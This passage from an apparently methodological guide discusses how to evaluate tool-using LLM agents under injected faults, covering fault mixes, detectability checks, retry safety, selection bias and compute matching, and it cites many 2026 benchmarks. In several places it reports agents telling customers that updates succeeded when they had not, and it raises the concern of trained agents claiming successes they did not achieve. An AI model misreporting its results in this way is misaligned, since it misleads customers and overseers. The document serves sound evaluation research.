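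The agents used Qwen3.5-2B, a small language model, in a simulated back office with 13 tools for handling orders, refunds and similar requests. Each tool call that could fail had a 25% chance of failing, and about three quarters of runs had at least one fault. Training used five fault types, and Sakib kept two others for testing.

| Fault type | What happens | Weight in training |
|---|---|---:|
| Transient failure | The call returns an error, and a retry gets a new draw | 0.45 |
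| Rate limit | Every call fails until the agent has waited | 0.15 |
| Stale read | The data may date from before the last change | 0.15 |
| Truncated list | The agent has to request the rest | 0.15 |
| Outage | The same request fails for the rest of the run | 0.10 |
| Time-out after a change | The change goes through, but the tool reports a time-out | Test only |
| Missing field | The response lacks one piece of data | Test only |

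Sakib trained three agents per arm, each from a different random seed, and tested each on 200 tasks with four schedules per task. All agents got the same test schedules. Sakib froze the decision rules on 8 September 2026. To pass the main test, the arm with shared schedules had to beat the other arm by at least 3 points in success rate, averaged over the course of training, and be ahead for all three seeds. On the held-out faults, the lower end of a 90% interval for the difference between the arms had to stay above −3 points.

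The final success rates were as follows. The last row is a reference group of two agents trained without faults.

| Training | No faults | Trained fault types | Held-out fault types |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Faults, shared schedules | 87.8% | 66.8% | 79.5% |
| Faults, separate schedules | 86.5% | 61.8% | 77.2% |
| No faults | 89.9% | 56.4% | 77.0% |

On the trained fault types, the agents with shared schedules finished 5.1 points ahead on average, with leads of 4.0, 1.0 and 10.2 points for the three seeds. But they missed the main criterion because, although their average lead during training was large enough at 3.7 points, they were 0.2 points behind for one seed. A parallel experiment, which replaced tool faults with random grading errors, also missed its main criterion, with an average lead of only 0.3 points. By Sakib's rules, the study did not confirm that shared schedules help agents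 learn, despite the higher final scores on trained faults.

On the two held-out fault types, the lead was 2.3 points, with a 90% interval from −0.4 to +5.2. The agents therefore passed the non-inferiority test, which means sharing schedules probably didn't lower performance on these types by more than 3 points. Both arms had practised with faults, so the result doesn't show that practice helped with new ones.

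Compared with the reference group, which trained without faults, fault training raised success rates by 5 to 10 points on the trained fault types but by only 0.2 to 2.5 points on the held-out types. Success without faults was 2 to 3 points lower. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have been confined to the faults used in training, although two reference agents are too few to be sure. Success rates may have been higher on the held-out types only because those faults were easier. The grader checked only the final state of the records, so the results can't show whether silent failures rose.

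Sakib also acknowledges that the test tasks were not an untouched test set. They were separate from the training tasks, but results from their pool had already been visible during calibration, in a pilot run and in a software check.

### Where the fault mix should come from

Sakib tuned the faults to have a noticeable effect on success, which makes sense for studying a training method. But the resulting fault weights aren't an estimate of what agents encounter in real use, so an airline that wants to predict how its agent will perform needs a more realistic mix.

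*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* derives a mix of faults from public reports. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The researchers collected discussions of problems and proposed code changes from 1,774 open-source MCP projects, and a language model classified 57,240 threads by the kind of failure and how long it lasted. Two researchers checked a sample of 117 threads, and a third settled disagreements. In the mix, 71.2% of faults are explicit errors, 19.1% are wrong or malformed content with no error message, and 9.7% are delays or missing responses.

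The MCP mix differs most from Sakib's in how long faults last. In the MCP mix, 91.3% of faults are permanent, meaning they recur until someone fixes the cause, and 0.75% are transient. In Sakib's mix, only outages, which have a weight of 10%, last the whole run whatever the agent does. An agent that had mainly learned to retry could do well under Sakib's mix and badly under the MCP mix.

Neither mix shows how often faults occur in practice. People are more likely to report a problem that keeps happening than a time-out that clears by itself, so the MCP study describes its mix as a stress test. The airline's own tool logs would be a better source, but they would not reveal faults that return plausible but wrong data, so the team would also have to compare a sample of tool responses with the booking database.

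The MCP study used its mix to compare two sizes of the open-weight model gpt-oss, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, in 1,350 runs. Faults cut the average task score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The larger model did not keep a larger share of its normal score, and it completed 91.1% of faulted runs, compared with 95.6% for the smaller one. The study concludes that scale does not improve fault tolerance for these two models, but the data can't rule out a modest benefit. The 95% interval for the difference in completion rates extends from 0.2 percentage points in the larger model's favour to 9.3 against it, and about half of the gap was present without faults.

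The larger model also met more faults, an average of 4.6 per run compared with 3.9 for the smaller one. The fault injector used a seed, but its draws also depended on the agent's earlier calls. Event-keyed draws would have given both models the same draw whenever they made the same call, though the averages might still have differed because a model that makes more calls meets more faults.

### Applying the results to another mix

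If a team reports success separately for each fault type, readers can work out what the results would be under a different mix. The overall success rate is

$$S=\sum_f w_f s_f$$

where $s_f$ is the success rate with fault type $f$ and $w_f$ is the share of runs that have it. To apply the results to another mix, keep the success rates and change the weights.

Suppose 300 of the airline's 400 runs per agent had a time-out and 100 had stale data.

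| | Untrained agent | Trained agent |
|---|---:|---:|
| Success with time-outs | 60% | 80% |
| Success with stale data | 60% | 40% |
| Overall, 75% time-outs and 25% stale data | 60% | 70% |
| Overall, 25% time-outs and 75% stale data | 60% | 50% |

The trained agent is 10 points better under the first mix and 10 points worse under the second. The two agents perform equally well when half the runs have time-outs. Publishing only the overall rates of 60% and 70% would hide that training made the agent worse with stale data.

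Reweighting assumes that the success rate for each fault type stays the same in the new setting, which may not be true if stale data are harder to spot there. It also loses precision when the new mix gives a lot of weight to a fault with few test runs. Under the second mix, 100 runs carry three quarters of the weight in the trained agent's score, and the score's margin of error grows from about 4 points to about 7. The calculation is simplest when each run has only one type of fault. If runs combine several, the team has to weight each run by how much more or less likely its whole schedule of faults is under the new mix.

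Reweighting can't make up for a fault that hardly occurred in the test. In the MCP experiment, only 9 of the 1,905 faults that fired were transient or intermittent, so we can't use its results to predict how those agents would do in a service where most time-outs clear on the second try.

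## Checking that an injected fault tests what the study says

A team can inject the same fault into two agents' runs and still learn nothing useful. Suppose a schedule makes the airline's fare lookup return a wrong price. An agent that changes the booking without looking up the fare never meets the fault. An agent that does look it up may have no way to find the right price, in which case it couldn't have avoided quoting the wrong one. Or suppose the change tool times out. If the fault clears on the next call, an agent that blindly repeats everything will pass. If the fault never clears and there is no other way to change a booking, every agent will fail.

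The team can look for these problems with four checks.

| Check | Question | How to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Delivered | Did the faulty response reach the agent? | Find the altered response among the messages the model received |
| Relevant | Does the task depend on what the fault changed? | Confirm that a wrong value would make the booking or the final message wrong |
| Detectable in time | Could the agent have found contrary evidence before relying on the false data? | Write out a run that finds it with the ordinary tools |
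| Survivable | Could the agent still do the task, and how? | Write out a run that recovers and finishes |

Relevance, detectability and survivability depend mostly on the task and the fault, so the team can check them before it tests any agent and drop a bad schedule from every arm. But a good schedule can still fail in a particular run, such as when the fault arrives with the agent one step from the end. For each faulted run, the team should also record whether the fault arrived, whether the agent used the affected fact, whether contrary evidence reached it first, and whether it still had a way to recover.

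Researchers who skip the delivery check may not know what they tested. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) injected lost and delayed responses but at first kept no receipts showing that either had happened. Xu classed all 500 of these runs on each of two platforms as unknown, then ran a new set with receipts. The team can also test the injector with scripts before testing any agent, as Li (2026) did in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* For example, a script that repeats every timed-out request should duplicate an action only if the first request went through.

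To check survivability, the team needs to know whether any response to the fault works, and which one. Kaynar and colleagues gave every task an alternative route to the answer, and *ToolBench-X*, the benchmark in *Beyond Function Calling* (2026), leaves at least one way to recover from each fault, such as retrying or checking another source. But in Kaynar and colleagues' experiments, each retry also had a 50% chance of clearing a time-out or similar fault, so an agent that always retries up to three times would get past 87.5% of these faults without working out what was wrong.

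### A booking update that never happened

The detectability check is the hardest of the four, because the agent decides what to read and when. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studies this with retail and airline tasks from τ-bench. In one of its faults, a customer asks for a flight change and the agent sends the update, but the harness blocks it and still returns "success". If the agent looks up the reservation afterwards, it can see that the old flight is still there.

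Suppose one agent tells a customer that the flight has changed before looking up the reservation. Another looks it up first, receives a record that still shows the old flight, and tells the customer the same thing. Both claims are false, but only the second agent already had evidence against its claim. Training an agent to check its work might prevent the first error but not the second.

To tell these cases apart, He and colleagues define valid counterevidence by five conditions. For the blocked update, they work as follows:

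- Authority: the reservation record is at least as authoritative as the "success" message.
- Entity: the record is for the same reservation.
- Scope: the agent read the record after this update attempt, and no later update has changed it.
- Independence: the harness hasn't altered the record to agree with the false message.
- Sufficiency: the record contradicts the message, given what the agent already knows about the task and its tools.

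They also define the first dependent use as the first message, tool call or handoff after the fault whose content depends on the affected fact. Telling the customer that the flight has changed is a dependent use, but looking up the reservation to check is not. Correct uses count too, so researchers can find this point even in runs where the agent didn't accept the false data.

Let $T_E$ be the step at which the agent has received all the counterevidence and $T_S$ the step of the first dependent use. He and colleagues include a fault only if they can show a possible run, using ordinary tools and information available to the agent, in which

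$$T_E < T_S < \infty$$

This shows that the agent could have found the evidence in time. They also determine whether it did in each run.

The benchmark has four ways of creating a fault, which He and colleagues call operators.

| Operator | False information | Counterevidence |
|---|---|---|
| ReturnDate | A return date that is too early | The outbound flight, in the same response |
| PaySource | The wrong category of payment method | The payment identifier, in the same response |
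| ItemOption | The wrong option for an ordered item | The product record, once the agent can match it to the item |
| WriteEffect | "Success" for an update that did not happen | The reservation record, read after the attempt |

He and colleagues ran five models in 1,191 faulted runs, and the fault took effect in 1,189. Their main analysis uses one run per model and case, which gives 141 runs with a blocked update. The agent accepted the false "success" in 101 of them. It saw contrary evidence before it first relied on the false result in 17 of those 101 runs, only afterward in 27, and never in the other 57. A report that agents "trusted the tool despite contrary evidence" in 101 runs would therefore be right about only 17 of them.

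The agents often accepted wrong values even when they had the evidence in time to catch them. With ReturnDate, the outbound flight was in the same response as the wrong return date, and the agents still accepted the wrong date in all 149 runs. With PaySource, they accepted the wrong payment category in 89 of 150 runs.

Late evidence still changed what the agents said. In 26 of the 27 runs where it arrived after the first use, the agent no longer endorsed the false claim at the end. In 14 of the 17 runs where it arrived before the first use, the agent still endorsed the claim. Withdrawing a false claim doesn't undo an action based on it, so the airline's team should record separately whether the agent avoided the error, later corrected what it said, and repaired any damage.

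### Why the team shouldn't select runs by what the agent read

It isn't fair to compare two agents only in the runs where both had timely evidence, because the agents largely determine which runs those are. With the blocked update, GPT-5.6 Luna saw the evidence before using the claim in all 29 of its runs, GPT-5.6 Terra in 2 of 25, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in none of 30. He and colleagues therefore call their comparisons between runs with early, late and no evidence descriptive, not causal.

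Selecting runs this way can even reverse a result. Suppose the airline tests each agent in 100 runs where the first update silently fails and a second attempt would work. Any run in which the agent doesn't check the booking ends in a silent failure. The untrained agent checks only in the 40 simplest cases and gets 36 of them right. The trained agent checks in all 100 and gets the same 36 right, plus 30 of the 60 harder ones. Over all 100 runs, the trained agent gets 66 right and the untrained agent 36, but if only runs with a check are counted, the untrained agent scores higher, at 90% to 66%.

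| | Untrained agent | Trained agent |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct, all runs | 36 of 100 (36%) | 66 of 100 (66%) |
| Correct, only runs where the agent checked | 36 of 40 (90%) | 66 of 100 (66%) |

The trained agent is much better, but it looks worse in the second row because it also checked the hard cases. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) gives the general rule that if a treatment affects a later variable, comparing people with the same value of that variable usually means comparing different kinds of people. Here the treatment is the training, and the later variable is whether the agent checked.

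Dropping runs where the fault never arrived can cause the same bias. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, time-outs fired in 99% of the runs meant to have them, but faults tied to one tool fired in only 71% to 74%, because some agents never called it. The study excluded the runs where no fault fired. If training taught an agent to avoid an unreliable tool, this exclusion would remove the runs in which the training helped.

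*SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for planning clinical trials, recommends analysing all participants in their assigned groups, whether or not they followed the treatment. The airline should likewise keep every run in its main comparison, including those where the agent never met the fault, and report fault delivery rates alongside it. If the injector malfunctions, the team can repeat the run in every arm.

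To test whether training helps an agent use evidence, the team can supply the evidence in every arm instead of waiting for the agent to look for it. For example, the harness could return the unchanged booking along with the "success" message. The prompts and tool descriptions also have to match across arms. When He and colleagues removed a cue to read the reservation back, the number of runs with timely evidence fell from 54 of 115 to none, and the number in which the agent accepted the false claim rose from 76 to all 115.

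### Measuring recovery against a run without faults

An agent that fails a faulted task may have been unable to do it even without the fault. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* therefore compares each faulted run with a fault-free run by the same model on the same task. The agent counts as recovered if both runs leave the environment in the same final state. The study gave six models 24 multi-step tasks, with at most one fault per run.

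As the previous section mentioned, two fault-free runs ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. This is the baseline for judging recovery, because even an agent that handled every fault perfectly would often end in a different state by chance. Recovery rates were within normal variation of this baseline after time-outs (59.6%), after a parameter changed its name (59.2%) and after a tool silently returned a wrong value (60.4%). Only a missing tool clearly lowered recovery, to 39.9%.

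The results look different when we measure whether the agent noticed the problem. Judging by what it wrote next, the agent treated the response as a problem in 91.3% of runs with a visible error and 58.8% of runs with a hidden one. Agents also reported a problem in 26.8% of comparable runs where the tool call had worked, so some of these apparent detections were probably false alarms. Timing doesn't explain the difference between visible and hidden errors, since time-outs and wrong values appeared at the same median step and agents noticed 91.6% of the time-outs.

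Recovery after hidden faults was normal partly because the study compared only the final state of the environment. An agent that reads a wrong balance and repeats it to the customer hasn't changed the database, so this measure can count it as recovered. The study also didn't apply a detectability check like the one in *SSCBench*. The study's self-test confirmed that the value had changed and kept its type, but not that the agent could have found anything to contradict it, so some of the 41% of hidden faults that agents missed may have been impossible to catch.

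Comparing a model with itself has another drawback for measuring the effect of training. If the agent fails a task in the same way with and without faults, the result is counted as a recovery. As with the robustness ratio, the score can also be too high for an agent that has got worse at ordinary work. The airline should therefore judge success by whether the final booking is correct, and use the fault-free runs to show how much of the failure the faults caused.

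### When to retry, switch or stop

If faults clear at random, a high score can reflect luck as much as good decisions. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) address this in *BENCH2ROBUST* by deciding in advance what each task requires. In some episodes the original tool still works, so retrying can succeed. In others they block that tool for the whole episode, so the agent has to switch to an equivalent one. In a third group they block every route, so the agent should stop and hand the task over.

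Unblocked tools still fail at random. Each call has a 40% chance of returning an error or corrupted data, with at most five random faults per episode and at most two in a row on the same tool. These limits prevent repeated faults from making a solvable task impossible.

Chen and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by reinforcement learning on 937 retail tasks and tested it on 402 others. They also tried a runtime memory, which leaves the model unchanged and adds prompt text that lists alternative tools, rules for recovery, and estimates of how often episodes succeeded after each error. The table shows average success over five evaluations, using the benchmark's original tools.

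| Agent | Without faults | With faults |
|---|---:|---:|
| Untrained | 64.3% | 20.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 64.5% | 26.4% |
| Runtime memory, no training | 65.3% | 36.9% |
| Both | 63.9% | 40.8% |

None of the methods noticeably changed success without faults, so the gains under faults didn't make the agents worse at ordinary work. But the memory alone added 16.8 points, compared with 6.3 for training alone, and training added only 3.9 points once the agent had the memory. This is why the airline needs an arm with a better prompt or harness. The size of the training effect is also uncertain because Chen and colleagues trained each model only once.

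After each test episode, the researchers updated the memory's estimates using the benchmark's success score, but a real service such as an airline often wouldn't know whether the agent had succeeded. Most of the memory's benefit didn't depend on these updates. On the full set of 1,339 tasks, which includes the training tasks, success was 23.2% without the memory, 37.8% with fixed estimates and 41.6% with updated ones.

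The average also doesn't show that errors may have shifted from one kind of fault to another. The memory raised success from 12.4% to 32.5% in episodes with time-outs, but lowered it from 33.8% to 29.2% in episodes where a tool returned plausible wrong facts. Adding training raised success in the wrong-fact episodes to 39.8%. Chen and colleagues give no margins of error for these figures, so the drop to 29.2% could be due to chance.

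The held-out results cover only tasks the agent could finish. Chen and colleagues used impossible tasks in training but couldn't score them, because the underlying benchmarks give no credit for stopping correctly. They also left correct stopping out of the training reward, to avoid teaching the agent to give up too soon. The share of episodes the agent handed over rose from 23.7% to 33.3% during training, but this doesn't show whether it handed over the right ones. We can't tell from the study whether the trained agent would stop honestly when nothing works or claim a success it didn't achieve. The airline's separate table for impossible tasks would show this.

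### Time-outs that hide a completed action

*BENCH2ROBUST* also assumes that a call that returns an error has never taken effect, so retrying a timed-out cancellation is always safe in its simulation. In real systems, a timed-out action may already have gone through, so an agent trained only where retries are safe could learn to repeat payments.

The usual protection is an idempotency key, a label that the agent or its software sends with a request. If the same key arrives twice, the service carries out the request only once. Xu tested these protections by replaying 96 stored model responses through different versions of the software that executes an agent's actions. In 200 cases where the software crashed after the action or a request arrived again, three simpler versions each repeated the action 117 times, while the full version with keys and recovery never did. In the later test with lost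 or delayed replies, the counts were 66 of 100 for the simpler versions and 0 of 100 for the full version.

Xu kept the keys but turned off reconciliation, the step that checks the outcome with the service after a crash. There were no duplicates, but the outcome stayed uncertain in all 100 known cases. An agent in that position can't honestly tell a customer that the booking has changed.

Xu's results also show why whether a fault is relevant depends on the task. The 34 lost-reply cases without duplicates all involved a status change that the service allows only from a particular earlier status, so the service rejected the second request. A test that used only such tasks would have found no duplicates in any version. The airline has a similar problem, because setting a booking to Thursday twice does no harm but charging the fare difference twice does.

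Some of these faults also fail the detectability check. Li tested live agents on time-outs where the request had never run, had already run, or was still on its way. When the request had already run, six frontier models duplicated the action in 0.5% of episodes, because they usually checked before retrying. When the request was still on its way and took effect 90 seconds after they sent it, they duplicated the action in 56% of episodes.

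Li proves that checking alone can't solve this. Suppose an agent sees a time-out, looks for the new record and finds nothing. If the request never ran, the agent has to send it again to finish the task. If the request is merely slow, the agent sees the same thing, but sending it again creates a duplicate. Any strategy that always finishes the task within time $T$ in the first case will therefore fail in the second if the delay is longer than $T$ plus the time a new record takes to become visible. Waiting works only if the agent knows the maximum delay. Without that limit or a key, the agent should report that the outcome is uncertain, so the team should score these cases with the impossible tasks.

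A retry can also be unsafe and still turn out well. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) scored each retry decision against all three possibilities: the request never ran, is still running, or has finished but isn't visible yet. In one condition, the study showed GPT-5.6 Luna the valid key alongside an invalid one labelled "candidate recovery key". In 40 decisions, the model retried with the valid key 10 times and with the invalid one 11 times. If the request had never run, all 21 retries would have produced the right result, so a test with only that case would have missed the 11 unsafe ones.

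The airline should therefore write at least two versions of each time-out on a payment or booking, one where the action went through and one where it didn't, with identical error messages. It can then check that nothing else reveals which version the agent is in. In Li's matched episodes, the agents' first action after the time-out was the same in 87% of pairs, compared with 82% when the same episode ran twice, so the agents apparently couldn't tell from the time-out alone which version they were in.

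## Matching compute and the number of attempts

A fault can raise an agent's success rate if recovering from it gives the agent extra attempts. Santos (2026), in *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, tested agents that work out the value-added tax (VAT) on sales between countries. One agent got 72% of cases right in normal runs and 88% in runs where Santos forced a time-out. After the time-out, the harness restarted the whole job and rejected any output that failed validation checks. These runs used about 2.9 times the usual number of tokens (the short pieces of text a model reads and writes). Santos concludes that the agent had in effect made about two extra attempts at each case, so its higher score doesn't show that it handles time-outs well.

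The 10-point gain of the airline's trained agent may likewise come from extra compute, which the people running the test may not see. In *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), the software that sends requests to the model tries each request up to three times and leaves the retries out of its records. This would bias the comparison if only one arm used the software, but it does no harm if every arm uses it. The same is true of a service that generates several answers and returns only one.

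Time limits and hardware can also affect scores. *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* reports experiments at Anthropic in which scores on one benchmark differed by 6 percentage points between the setups with the most and least computing resources.

A reasonable rule for repeating broken runs can still favour one arm. *HippoCamp* (2026), a benchmark for agents on personal computers, repeats a run after a time-out, a tool failure or an empty answer, but not after a wrong answer. Because a similar rule would repeat only visible failures, the airline's untrained agent could get a second attempt on up to 30% of tasks and the trained agent on only 10%. The team should count these repeats as attempts.

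### What to log in training and in testing

The airline pays for training once and for test-time compute on every customer request. Training one arm without faults on the same training budget shows whether practice with faults helped more than other practice. Matching the test-time budget shows whether the trained agent does better with the same resources per request. The team needs separate records for the two budgets.

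| | Training | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Episodes (practice runs), and how many had a fault | Attempts per task, including automatic retries and discarded samples |
| Model use | Tokens generated and optimiser steps (updates to the model's weights) | Input, cached and output tokens, including any used by a judge |
| Tools and time | Tool calls and chip-hours | Turns, tool calls and elapsed time |
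| Outside help | Example runs or corrections from a stronger "teacher" model | Hints, memory and checks supplied by the harness |
| Choices | Settings and saved versions tried before the final one | Limits, and which runs hit them |

Two arms that match on one of these measures usually differ on others. Practice runs with faults tend to be longer, so the same number of episodes gives the fault-trained agent more tokens to learn from. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), a study of training for programming agents, gave each arm 48 hours on an H100 chip in its smaller comparisons. It warns that arms given equal chip time may not complete equal numbers of runs. The airline's team should choose one measure to match in advance and report the rest. If a teacher model shows the fault-trained agent how to recover, the arm trained without faults should get a similar number of teacher runs on ordinary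 tasks, because otherwise the gain could come from the teacher.

Equal step limits don't guarantee equal compute at test time. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) compared plain web agents with agents that had modules for storing skills or memories. The agents with modules used more tokens in 10 steps than a plain agent used in 15. Much of their advantage disappeared when the plain agent could take enough steps to use a similar number of tokens.

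### The same cap for both agents

The simplest comparison gives both agents the same limit on steps, tokens or time. It shows which agent does better under that limit, so it is most useful when the airline already knows what limit it will set in service. The agents may still use different amounts, since one may finish far below the limit.

A cap also turns slow successes into failures. Suppose 60 of the trained agent's 280 successes took more than 20 steps, compared with 12 of the untrained agent's 240. With a 20-step cap, the trained agent would succeed in 220 runs (55%) and the untrained one in 228 (57%), so the ranking would reverse. A low cap can also hide silent failures. If an agent would have reported a false success at step 25, a 20-step cap stops it first, and the run becomes a visible failure.

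*Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) compared ways of getting small language models to solve maths problems, with each call capped at 1,024 tokens. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the cap cut off long solutions before the final answer. Methods that produced a single solution lost 10% or more of their answers, but methods that sampled several and took a vote lost well under 1%, because they needed only some of the solutions to finish. The cap could also change whether a method beat the baseline. For the largest model, asking it to pick the best of eight solutions scored 2.4 points below the baseline on all 150 problems, but 2.7 points above it on the 109 that every method had answered. Those 109 were probably easier, so neither result is clearly the right one.

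If the airline has no limit in mind, it can follow Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. For version 4.0, its developers ran the tasks with plenty of time, processing power and memory, then chose limits that didn't affect the scores. The team can also record runs under a high cap and work out what would have happened under lower ones. This second method works only if the agent doesn't know its limit, since an agent that knows it has 20 steps may plan differently.

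### Success against cost

Plotting success against compute shows how each agent performs at every level of compute, so the comparison doesn't depend on a single cap. Mirzaei built such a curve for repeated sampling, which means asking a model the same question several times and keeping the most common answer. For each question, Mirzaei generated 16 solutions and repeatedly drew smaller groups from them to estimate accuracy at each level of compute. With Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, accuracy rose from 90.1% at 285 tokens per question to 93.4% at 4,560. A more elaborate method is worth the compute it uses only if it scores above this curve.

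The result can depend on which tokens count. Mirzaei counted only the tokens the models wrote. But a model that chooses among eight solutions also has to read them all, and counting that text made the method look worse. Long agent sessions have a similar problem because the model rereads its history at every step. Services often cache that text and charge less for it, so the log should list cached tokens separately.

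Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, worked out a reference line for tasks where every attempt gets a score and the best one counts. Suppose one agent makes $n$ independent attempts and another makes $m$, all of the same quality. The best attempt overall is equally likely to be any of the $n+m$, so the odds that it belongs to the first agent are $n$ to $m$. On the Elo scale, a rating system from chess, tenfold odds are worth 400 points. The first agent's advantage is therefore

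$$400\log_{10}\left(\frac{n}{m}\right)$$

Making ten times as many attempts adds 400 points on any such task, so an agent that gains less than that from ten times the tokens would do better to use them on new attempts. The researchers ran four agent systems on 14 open-ended tasks, with up to 100 million tokens per session. Several systems gained faster than this reference line at first, but at the largest budgets all four gained more slowly than it on the combined tasks.

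How an agent divides its token budget among sessions therefore affects its results. On a shape-packing puzzle, three sessions that shared 100 million tokens beat one long session by 264 points and ten short ones by 355. A 264-point lead corresponds to about an 82% chance of finding the better solution. An untrained agent can look weak just because it divided its budget badly, so the airline's team should use separate practice tasks to choose the split before the test.

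A single figure such as tokens per success is easier to report than a curve. *KernelGenBench* (2026), a benchmark for writing fast code for AI chips, found that specialised agents used an average of 4.99 million tokens per success, compared with 1.45 to 3.33 million for the general agent Claude Code. This was partly because the specialised agents kept making the code faster after it was correct. Tokens per success also leaves out the harm failures cause, so the airline should report silent failures next to it.

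### Letting the untrained agent try again

The most direct test of the value of training is to give the untrained agent the same compute budget as the trained agent and let it use the extra compute for more attempts. This shows whether the airline could have got the same result by trying again.

Suppose the untrained agent gets one retry after each visible failure. Let $s$ be its success rate on the first attempt, $v$ its visible failure rate and $q$ the chance that the retry succeeds. Its final success rate is

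$$S=s+vq$$

If the two attempts are independent, $q$ equals $s$, and the agent succeeds on 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.60 = 78% of tasks. It makes 1.3 attempts per task on average. The retry can also fail silently, which raises the silent failure rate from 7% to 7% + 0.30 × 7% = 9.1%.

| Outcome | Untrained, one attempt | Untrained, one retry | Trained, one attempt | Trained, one retry |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
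| Correct | 60% | 78% | 70% | 77% |
| Visible failure | 30% | 9% | 10% | 1% |
| Silent failure | 7% | 9.1% | 15% | 16.5% |
| Needless stop | 3% | 3.9% | 5% | 5.5% |
| Attempts per task | 1 | 1.3 | 1 | 1.1 |

The untrained agent with a retry does better on every outcome than the trained agent with a single attempt. A retry raises the trained agent's success rate by only 7 points, because it has few visible failures left to retry. When both agents have a retry, their success rates are about the same, but the trained agent has nearly twice as many silent failures.

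The compute budgets match only if the trained agent uses about 1.3 times as much compute per run as the untrained agent. The ratio would have to be higher if visible failures tend to run until the step limit, because the runs that the untrained agent repeats would then use more compute than its average run.

The second attempt should also start from the state the first one left. Restoring the booking database between attempts would make retries look safer than they are, because the airline can't undo a real payment that way. The harm flag has to cover both attempts. An outage should last into the retry, but a passing time-out should be sampled again.

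### Why retries help less than the calculation suggests

The 78% figure is based on the assumption that a task the agent has just failed is no harder than any other. In practice, the tasks left after the first attempt tend to be the hard ones. Suppose 300 of the 400 tasks are easy, with a success rate of 75%, and 100 are hard, with a success rate of 15%. The overall rate is still 60%. If 48 of the 120 visible failures come from easy tasks and 72 from hard ones, the retries add about 36 + 11 = 47 successes instead of 72, and the success rate reaches 71.7%.

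That is still slightly above the trained agent's success rate on a single attempt. The untrained agent matches the trained one if a third of its retries succeed, because 0.60 + 0.30 × ⅓ = 0.70. The team can measure the share of retries that succeed instead of assuming that attempts are independent.

In *The Retry Tax*, Huang (2026) used existing runs of OpenHands, a programming agent, to estimate how much retries help. The agent completed 59.7% of tasks with one attempt and 70.0% with up to four. If the attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed on every task, four of them would have completed about 97%. The cost per completed task rose from about $0.70 to $1.32, so each additional completion cost roughly $5. In the airline's calculation with independent attempts, the number of attempts per success doesn't rise, since 1.3 attempts for a 78% success rate is the same ratio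 as one attempt for 60%.

*Why Retrying Fails* (2026) describes another reason why attempts aren't independent. When an agent tries again in the same conversation, its earlier mistakes are still in the text it reads. One programming agent's success rate rose from 76.1% with one attempt to 81.2% with three in the same conversation, whereas independent attempts would have reached 98.6%. Starting afresh removes the old mistakes, but the attempts still aren't independent because the task is just as difficult each time. Another agent, USEagent, rose from 33.2% with one attempt to 49.5% with five fresh ones, whereas independent attempts would have reached 86.7%.

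Independence is a better assumption when random faults cause most failures. In *AEROS* (2026), a study of software for embodied agents such as robots, one step failed at random half the time. A single retry raised success from 49% to 79% in 100 trials, close to the 75% that independence predicts. The 78% figure is therefore most realistic if the airline's faults are mostly short, random time-outs.

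### Who chooses the best attempt

Retrying after visible failures needs no answer key, but retrying after every failure does, because some failures aren't visible. If the airline's harness could recognise all the failures, one independent retry would raise success to 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.60 = 84%. The last 6 points would come from information that the airline doesn't have when the agent is in service. Huang's policy also stops only at a verified success, so it applies only where a service can check the result. The same condition applies to pass@k, a score that counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeded.

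The baseline should therefore use only a selector that the airline could run in live use, such as a database check or a judge model, and the compute budget should include what the selector uses. The agent's own report is a poor selector because silent failures pass it, which is why these failures rise in the retry calculation.

In Mirzaei's study, accuracy depended heavily on how the final answer was selected. With eight solutions per question from Qwen2.5-3B on MATH-500, keeping the most common answer gave 69.3% accuracy. Asking the model to pick the best of the same eight gave 52.0%, below the 55.7% for a single sampled solution. With the 7B model, the gap between the two methods shrank to 1.3 points, which could be chance. An airline can't let an agent change a booking eight times and keep the most common result, but it could compare several proposed changes before making one.

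### Gains that shrink or survive at equal cost

Mirzaei's main comparison was between each method and repeated sampling that used the same number of tokens. Many of the methods had the model check its own work. In Self-Refine, for example, the model criticises and rewrites its answer three times. Mirzaei tested seven methods on models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and four of them on a 7-billion-parameter model, using 150 questions from each of two maths benchmarks.

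No method was reliably better than repeated sampling in any of the 36 comparisons. In ten, the method was reliably worse, though only two remained so after a stricter correction for the number of comparisons. All ten involved a model judging or rewriting its own answers. On MATH-500 with the 7B model, Self-Refine scored 66.7%, while repeated sampling scored 73.0% with the same number of tokens.

Another method, Reflexion, retries only when the model labels its own answer as wrong. The smallest model labeled all its answers as correct, so it never retried, and its scores were those of a single attempt. A team that tests a recovery method should therefore log how often the method runs.

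These results show that a gain over one attempt isn't enough to credit the method. They cover small models and maths problems with one right answer, where counting votes is easy and a critique has little to improve. Checking could still help agents, which can get new information by, for example, looking up a booking.

*EvoMAS* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a gain that mostly remained when a single agent was given the same number of tokens. The system designs a team of agents for each task, has a language model judge the results, and revises the designs before choosing one. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it solved 79.1% of SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, using about 31 million tokens per task. A single agent solved 70.4% with 2.7 million tokens. When the researchers ran the single agent repeatedly until it had also used 31 million, it solved 71.4%, so 7.7 points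 of the original 8.7-point gain remained.

However, repeating a single agent may have been a weak use of the budget. With the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, repeated runs solved 33.6% of problems, no more than a single run did. Ten separate attempts with a judge choosing among them solved 37.8% using 40 million tokens, and EvoMAS solved 42.7% using 29 million. Hu and colleagues give no such comparison for the newer model. In an appendix, they also report a score of 72.2% for EvoMAS with Claude Sonnet 4.5, apparently on the same benchmark. That score would reduce the gain to less than a percentage point.

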